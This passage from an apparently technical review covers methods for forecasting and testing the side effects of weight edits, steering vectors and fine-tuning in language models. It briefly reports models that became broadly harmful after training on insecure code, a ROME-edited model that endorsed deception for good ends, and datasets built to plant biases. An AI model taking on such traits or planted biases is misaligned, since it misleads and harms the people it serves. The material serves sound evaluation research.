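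The value of 0.7 comes from plots of real edits. Below it, other facts hardly changed, and above it the changes grew quickly. They also varied more, so some very similar facts stayed almost unchanged. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a fact won't change much than a high score is that it will.

Baser and colleagues compared GradSim and CLaRE across five editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT) and three models. GradSim's Spearman correlations with the measured changes ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 and CLaRE's from 0.70 to 0.92, and CLaRE's correlation was higher in all 30 comparisons. For several reasons, these results are not enough to conclude that activations are better predictors than gradients.

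Qin and colleagues wanted to predict whether the new correct answer would become more likely, so the direction of the change mattered, while Baser and colleagues measured only its size, using the length of the change in the logits or the absolute change in the old answer's log-probability. A gradient cosine of -0.8 predicts a large change in the opposite direction. If facts are ranked by the signed cosine, that fact is placed near the bottom, and GradSim scores worse for a forecast that may have been right. Ranking by the absolute value would be fairer.

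The choice of pairs matters as well. For each model, Baser and colleagues picked 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts, which they had measured in a trial run with AlphaEdit. Most pairs in the full collection have similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, where little happens, so a random sample would contain far fewer large changes. A wide range makes a correlation higher. For a straight-line relationship, a correlation of $r$ in such a sample corresponds to

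$$r_{\text{random}} = \frac{r\,k}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

among random pairs, where $k$ is the standard deviation of the shifts among random pairs divided by that in the sample. If $k$ is one half, 0.85 becomes 0.63. The formula is for ordinary correlations and only illustrates the size of the problem. Both scores faced the same pairs, so CLaRE's lead might survive in a random sample, but the correlations themselves probably wouldn't.

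The paper also reports two different ranges for CLaRE's correlation with the logit shift in Llama3, without explaining the difference. The correlation is 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison, but 0.62 to 0.71 for the recommended layer in the analysis of different layers, although both used the same editing methods and reportedly the same pairs. Even the lower figures would beat GradSim, whose best result for that measure in Llama3 was 0.47.

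### Why a similarity score can't supply the new answer

CLaRE does not use the answers to the prompts, so its forecast is the same whether an edit changes the capital of Denmark to London or to Oslo. The forecast is also the same for every editing method. CLaRE gives a pair of facts the same score whichever one is edited, although the share of an edit that reaches the other fact can depend on which one the editor changes. When two prompts start with the same words up to the end of the subject, as in "Messi plays for" and "Messi was born in", their activations at that point are identical and the score is 1, even though one fact may need to change and the other to stay.

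GradSim uses the old answers to both questions. If the editor makes "United States" less likely as DiCaprio's citizenship, a positive score suggests that "English" will also become less likely as his language. The score doesn't indicate which word will replace "English".

An edited model often responds with neither its old answer nor the correct one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers after ROME edits in each of three models. The models had kept their old answers in only 21% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they either declined to answer, with words such as "unknown", or gave another wrong object or unrelated text. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict that an answer will change without knowing whether the new answer will be correct.

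The scores are most useful after someone has listed which facts must stay the same and which must change. Among the facts that must stay the same, those with high scores are the ones to check first. For a fact that must change, a low score suggests that the edit won't change it, so the editor may have to change it separately.

### Planning both lists together

Some newer editing methods start from such lists. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* first tests five methods on them in GPT-J. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should change, but it lost the right answer for 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit had the second-best result on facts that should change, at 66.8%, and the worst on facts that should stay the same, at 71.2%.

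The paper then sorts the edits into three equal groups by each of three quantities that a forecaster can calculate before editing.

| Quantity | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the keys of the edited and the other fact | Most successes at medium values | More damage at higher values |
| Gradient similarity | More successes at higher values, with most methods | Weaker relation |
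| Density of the keys of the facts that should stay | No comparable gain | More damage at higher values |

With $n$ such keys $k_j$ and their average $\bar k$, the density is

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \|k_j - \bar k\|^2\right)^{-1}$$

so keys that lie at a distance of 0.5 from their average have a density of 4, and halving the distance raises it to 16. The formula doesn't include the edited fact's own key. A dense group may be at risk because one shift affects all of its members at once, but the study only shows that density and damage occur together.

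The pattern for gradient similarity agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that gradient similarity works better for required changes than for unwanted ones. The medium values in the first row also make sense. If two facts have very similar keys but need different new answers, one change to the matrix can hardly produce both answers. If the keys are too different, the edit may not affect the second fact.

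The paper's own method, JNO, searches jointly for new values for all the facts that should change. It penalises different values for facts with similar keys, and large changes to facts whose keys resemble those of facts that should stay the same. Before changing the weights, it inserts each planned value into the model and checks whether the model produces the intended answer. It refuses the edit if the main fact fails this check, or if more than one related fact does. This check is a limited forecast of failure, and it covers only the facts that should change.

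In Llama3-8B, JNO scored 72% on both logical generalisation and relation specificity, compared with 63% and 59% for the best rival on each, but the success rate of the requested edits fell slightly, from 99% to 96%. Refusing bad plans also seems to help the other edits. The check stopped 3.7% of requests, which alone could have added at most 3.7 points to a score, yet each of the five scores for related facts was 5.6 to 6.6 points higher than when every edit was applied. The researchers edited one model many times in a row, so the refused edits would presumably have damaged the results of others.

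JNO can only protect or update facts on its lists, which it builds with logical rules and a language model. Another model audited the lists and found about 90% of them free of errors. Replacing 30% of the listed facts with unrelated ones cut logical generalisation from 72% to 65%. The paper also points out that two edits can have identical effects on every listed fact but different effects on an unlisted one, so testing the listed facts can't distinguish the edits.

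### Finding unlisted facts and repairing them

A similarity score can help fill that gap. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, compared two ways of choosing facts to check after editing GPT2-XL. One follows links in a database of about 30,000 facts, so that facts about the same person are neighbours. The other links facts whose embeddings (vectors that represent their text) are similar.

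They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less likely under the model. After 50 or 200 MEMIT edits, perplexity rose by 2.6 to 4.1 on average for facts with no database link to an edited fact, but changed by at most 1.1 for facts with no link by embedding similarity. Distance in the embeddings was therefore a better sign that a fact was safe than distance in the database. After 50 ROME edits to scattered facts, the choice of distance hardly mattered, because average perplexity rose by more than 600 even for facts without a link of either kind.

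Wang and colleagues report that checking similar facts found 90% of the total effect with 10% of the computation. They then used the edited model to find the facts with the largest rises and edited those back to their original answers. Repairing five facts worked better than repairing ten, apparently because each repair is another edit with its own side effects. Only the choice of facts to check is a forecast, since the repair depends on measurements of the edited model. The results come from a single small model.

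### How one new text spreads

Ordinary training also changes weights, but without calculating a target for each fact. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied what happens when a model learns one odd text. One such text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand and polluted water.

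They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 texts around 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" and "electrician", with 110 texts for each. For 20 to 40 training steps, they replaced one of the eight examples in each step with the same text. They then compared the keyword's probability before and after training on unrelated prompts with the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If $w$ is the keyword and $q$ one of these prompts, the amount of spread is

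$$S = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w\mid q)}{P_{\text{before}}(w\mid q)}$$

A rise from 0.0002 to 0.02 gives a score of 100, although the model would still choose the word only once in fifty times.

Of eight properties measured before training, the best predictor was the probability the model gave to the keyword in the new text. The lower this probability was, the more the keyword spread. Keywords above a rough threshold of one in a thousand hardly spread. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among the 110 texts for each keyword. Those texts share the same test prompts and the same probabilities in the score's denominator, so the way the score is built can't explain the pattern. Three exposures were enough to produce the pattern, even when they were 20 training steps apart.

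An experiment supports the idea that surprise causes the spread. The researchers added intermediate explanations to the 48 texts with the worst spread to make the keyword less surprising. Spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. The new versions differed from the originals in more than surprise, but simply rewording the texts or adding logical consequences reduced spread less.

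Nobody knows the mechanism yet. Sun and colleagues expected models to spread a word more as they memorised the text better, but this was true only of PaLM-2, not of Llama or Gemma. The link between a word's surprise and its spread was also much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead of training on it. A person preparing training data can still run the unedited model over it and look for important words with a probability below one in a thousand. This check takes one forward pass per text and shows the likely theme of the spread, but not which sentences the word will turn up in.

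Spread to other themes was much smaller. When the researchers trained on two texts with different themes at once, each spread about as much as it had alone, so separate forecasts for a few unrelated texts may still hold when a model is trained on them together. They may not hold for a training set with thousands of examples.

### Forecasting traits from a training set

For whole training sets, a forecaster usually cares about traits such as sycophancy rather than single words. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, forecast these from the direction $v$ that corresponds to the trait. They compare each reply $y_i$ in the training data with the reply $y_i'$ that the untrained model gives to the same prompt $x_i$:

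$$\text{projection difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $h$ is the average activation over a reply. If the training replies average 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own replies average 1, the difference is 2. If both average 3, the difference is zero, because the data contains nothing more sycophantic than what the model already writes. The researchers found that datasets with larger differences led to larger increases in the trait after fine-tuning. The forecast requires generating replies with the unedited model, but no training. It covers only traits for which someone has built a direction, and like any steering vector that direction may include other features of the texts it came from.

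Other researchers look for changes that nobody has named in advance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a language model read a dataset and list the changes in behaviour it expects, each specific enough to test and tied to something in the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) includes a similar judgement and a keyword search among its baselines. Its test data includes sets designed to create a bias about pandas or Ronald Reagan, as well as insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. This last effect is hard to predict by reading the data, because the replies don't contain the kind of bad behaviour that later appears.

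Some change would have happened with any data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on text that expressed no animal preference still changed how often they named particular animals as favourites. Animals with a higher starting probability fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two kinds of data, but in no consistent direction. This need not conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that unlikely words spread most, because they measured how many times more likely a word became. A word can become a hundred times more likely while its probability rises by only two percentage points. A forecast that a dataset will raise a trait should be judged against a second model trained on neutral data, because part of the measured rise may be ordinary fluctuation.

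A model's earlier training can also determine what else an edit changes. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers first trained models on material designed to link two behaviours, after which the models showed little or no sign of either. Further training on the first behaviour then increased both, but in models that had skipped the linking stage it increased only the first. Testing for these behaviours before the final training would have shown little difference between the two groups, and the final dataset was the same for both. To predict the different results, a forecaster would have had to know the models' training history or find some trace of the link in their activations.

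## Checking a forecast with a small trial

Forecasters can miss some effects of an edit because they wouldn't know what to look for in the unedited model. For example, earlier training may have tied another behaviour to the edit's target. A small trial with the edited model can catch some of these effects. Trials also show how far to trust a forecasting method, provided the test doesn't supply answers the method wouldn't have in practice.

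### Holding out whole edits and whole targets

Put the measured effects in a table with a row for each edit and a column for each affected behaviour or fact. Hiding random cells makes the test too easy, because the visible cells may give away the hidden one. If every effect has the form $s_i t_j$, as the elaboration pattern in steering roughly does, then

$$M_{ij} = \frac{M_{il}\,M_{kj}}{M_{kl}}$$

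Suppose vector A changes example-giving by 0.40 and brevity by -0.48, and vector B changes example-giving by 0.20. A formula that assumes the two vectors have proportional effects forecasts that B will change brevity by -0.24, without using any information about the model. Someone with a new vector hasn't measured any of its effects, so in a table with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour, a fair test hides the vector's whole row. To test forecasts for a behaviour that nobody has measured, it hides the whole column. Ong and colleagues ran both tests. With weight edits, all facts about one subject should go on the same side of the split between fitting and test data, because they share a key at the edited layer.

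The forecast also has to beat both the target average (each behaviour's average change under other edits) and the majority sign (the more common direction of change). Hit rates can mislead unless they are compared with simple baselines like these. Ong and colleagues tested methods for predicting which two behaviours were most likely to change. So many behaviours changed that a random choice would have been right 42% of the time on Gemma-3-4B and 53% on Qwen2.5-7B. Methods that used other vectors' measured effects were right 82% to 92% of the time, mainly because they picked behaviours that respond to almost any vector.

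Subtracting each behaviour's average effect from the measurements and scoring the forecast again shows what the forecast adds beyond that average. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlation for Ong and colleagues' forecast fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the forecast's modest accuracy therefore came from predicting the effect of the particular vector, rather than the behaviour's average effect.

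### How repeatable the trial is

Noise in the trial limits the score of even a perfect forecast. If two halves of the prompts give results that correlate at $r$, the highest correlation to expect with the full trial is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

On Gemma-3-4B, $r$ was 0.52 for new vectors, which gives a ceiling of 0.83, so a forecast that scores 0.35 has a lot of room to improve. If $r$ had been 0.10, the ceiling would have been 0.43, and the same forecast would have been close to the best possible.

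Noise also limits how small an effect a trial can detect. With 96 prompts, the smallest detectable effect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on the judge's four-point scale. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so a trial with 24 prompts could detect only effects above about 0.2 points. The median side effect in the full study was roughly that size, so the smaller trial would miss about half of them.

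Conclusions about a single kind of prompt require even more data. After Ong and colleagues subtracted each vector's average effect on each behaviour, the remaining differences between kinds of prompt correlated at only 0.28 across the two halves.

### Choosing cases without looking at the outcome

A sample chosen for its results can't give a reliable estimate of a forecast's accuracy. CLaRE's test pairs have this problem because they were chosen to cover a wide range of measured shifts. The largest effects in any trial are also partly due to chance, so they need to be confirmed on new prompts. Ong and colleagues used half of their prompts to pick pairs of behaviours with opposite effects on each other. Depending on the model, 92% to 99% of those pairs showed the same pattern on the other half.

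The trial should include a random sample of the targets that the forecast doesn't flag, because testing only the flagged ones can't reveal what the forecast missed. If 59 randomly chosen unflagged facts all stay the same, the forecaster can be 95% confident that the edit changes fewer than 5% of the unflagged facts, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Kramár and colleagues similarly bound the probability that AtP\* has missed important components.

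### Correcting many forecasts with a few measurements

A random sample can also improve the forecasts nobody has checked. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that first-order errors on one prompt often lean the same way. Their method, Guided-AP, makes 256 exact measurements for a layer of Gemma-2-9B that has 14,336 neurons:

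1. Compute the first-order forecast $g_i$ for every neuron with one backward pass.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their forecasts, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons one at a time to get their true effects $\Delta_i$ and the errors $e_i = \Delta_i - g_i$.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest forecasts.
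5. Use the true effect for every measured neuron, and add the median of the 64 errors to every other forecast.

Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. Their median is 0.03, so a forecast of 0.20 for an unmeasured neuron becomes 0.23. If the mean, 0.124, were used instead, one unusual neuron would distort the forecasts for all the others. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

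The obvious alternative is to use the same computing time to measure exactly the effects with the largest forecasts, and leave the other forecasts unchanged. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect, on 30 prompts per task.

| Task | First-order forecast | Largest forecasts checked | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.47% | 1.29% | 0.95% |
| Facts | 1.83% | 1.73% | 1.23% |
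| Verb agreement | 1.40% | 0.91% | 0.72% |

Guided-AP's average error on the full set of 100 prompts per task was 17% to 26% lower than the competing method's. It was 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B.

The sample needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest forecasts, the correction increased the error in eight of the nine combinations and almost doubled it on the name task in Gemma. Neurons with large forecasts have unusual errors, so their median error is the wrong correction for the other neurons.

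These gains are small in absolute terms because the uncorrected forecasts were already within 2%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction mainly helps someone who needs good estimates of many small effects. It compares well with curvature corrections. On the name task, correcting 256 neurons with Hessian-vector products took 18.7 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.32%, while Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds.

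Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then added each head's average error to its average forecast on new prompts. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% for factual completions but raised it by 52% for names in Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the increase to having measured the heads with the largest forecasts. Such a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Where it did help, they estimate that it saves more work than it takes after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

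The same procedure could correct first-order forecasts for hundreds of steering vectors by sampling vectors instead of neurons, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. If about half the sampled errors were positive and half negative, their median would be close to zero and the correction would barely change the forecasts.

### What a trial costs

In Ong and colleagues' design, testing one vector takes 20 replies to each of 96 prompts, or 1,920 replies. Scoring each reply on 67 behaviours produces 128,640 scores. If a forecast narrows the list to ten behaviours, the test needs only 19,200 scores, but the model still has to generate all 1,920 replies.

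For each of the six kinds of prompt, a full run took 12 to 17 GPU-hours to generate the replies and about 18 to score them. Dividing these figures evenly among 67 vectors gives a rough estimate of the GPU time a smaller trial would need.

| Trial | Replies | Scores | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, 67 behaviours | 1,920 | 128,640 | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| One vector, 10 behaviours | 1,920 | 19,200 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
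| 50 vectors, 67 behaviours | 96,000 | 6,432,000 | 134 to 157 |
| 5 of the 50, 67 behaviours | 9,600 | 643,200 | 13 to 16 |

Forecasting also takes work, because its probes need up to about 2,000 scored replies from the unsteered model, about as many as a full trial of one vector. For a single vector on a new model, forecasting therefore takes more work than it saves. It saves work overall when there are many candidates, because one set of probes serves them all and ruling out a vector avoids the 1,920 replies needed for its full trial. However, an imperfect ranking could rule out the best vector.

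A short list also misses effects. Someone who used Ong and colleagues' forecast to choose half of the pairs it covered for checking would have found only 62% to 69% of the largest tenth of side effects. A list of ten should therefore include both the behaviours the forecast ranks highest and behaviours that respond to most vectors.

### Effects that nobody listed

For weight edits, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines narrow and broad checks. It tests other prompts that call for the same words as the edited one, measures the change in next-token probabilities on random text, and checks the likelihood of Wikipedia text and scores on general benchmarks. It also repeats the benchmark tests after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 accumulated edits, applying the edits in three different orders. These tests can show that something changed, but a benchmark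 score gives little idea of what changed.

Pope and colleagues describe the changes by comparing the original and modified models' free-text replies to groups of related prompts. One language model reads 20 replies from each model and writes a statement of how they differ. A second language model is given the statement and one reply to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote it, and scores how well the reply fits each model. They count the statement as confirmed only if these scores distinguish the two models after a correction for testing many statements.

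The table gives the average number of confirmed statements over three runs, with the number proposed in each heading.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135) | Sentence openings (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Besides drifting toward Albanian and Soviet themes, the ROME-edited model turned ordinary questions into psychological questionnaires and endorsed deception for good ends more readily. The unlearned model often left sentences blank or filled them with vague or wrong details, and none of the statements about it mentioned Harry Potter. The personality prompts alone would have revealed no side effects of unlearning.

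Pope and colleagues also gave a model 36 known personas through its instructions. Their method identified each persona in every run, but from only 65% of the prompt groups on average. It identified opposition to LGBTQ rights from only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to express that view. The method can also miss rare failures and anything that appears only in long replies or conversations, since it compared single replies of at most 112 tokens. The results also depend on the judge model. Using either of two other judges reduced the average number of confirmed statements per set of prompts after the ROME edits from 29 to 14 or 17. Outside models cost about $0.09 per statement, not including the cost of generating at least 16,000 replies for each set of prompts.

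Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare the activations of the original and modified models instead. Their method, MNEME, needs the modified model, so it detects changes after they have happened, although the paper's subtitle describes it as predicting side effects. It trains a version of a sparse autoencoder on both models' activations for 200 million tokens of general text. It then finds features that became stronger or weaker, and has a language model describe them.

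After researchers made three models forget hazardous knowledge, MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying the subjects in which the models' scores on a general-knowledge benchmark had fallen. It was less accurate on a model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, at 68.2% according to the paper's results section and 50% according to its introduction.

The 68.2% is hard to interpret because a method that flagged every case would have scored 100%. MNEME's recall was also 68.2% and its precision was 100%, which is possible only if every case in the test was a real change. The scores for two tests of fine-tuning that weakened safety follow the same pattern. On one of them, Kassem and colleagues report 92.9% for MNEME and 94.1% for GPT-4o, which guessed the effects from the kind of training alone. GPT-4o's guess is the only real forecast in the comparison, but its higher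 score may just mean that it flagged more, since the test had no cases where nothing changed.

MNEME also needs access to both models' activations, and the general text it uses may contain too few examples of a rare ability to reveal that ability's loss. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that simpler methods relying on a language model are competitive with one based on sparse autoencoders, so comparing the two models' replies is a sensible place to start.

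### Deciding how much to test

- Accept the forecast if mistakes are cheap to undo and the calculation is exact for the output that matters. A first-order forecast also qualifies if its reliability score is low and similar forecasts were accurate on a random sample of edits.
- Run a targeted trial if the important targets are known and the method has beaten the target average and the majority sign on held-out edits. Test those targets, the ones that respond to most edits, and a random sample of the rest.
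- Run a broad trial if many people will use the edited model, if nobody has tested this kind of edit on it before, or if a targeted trial turns up a change that the forecast missed. Compare free text on several unrelated sets of prompts, and confirm each finding on new ones.
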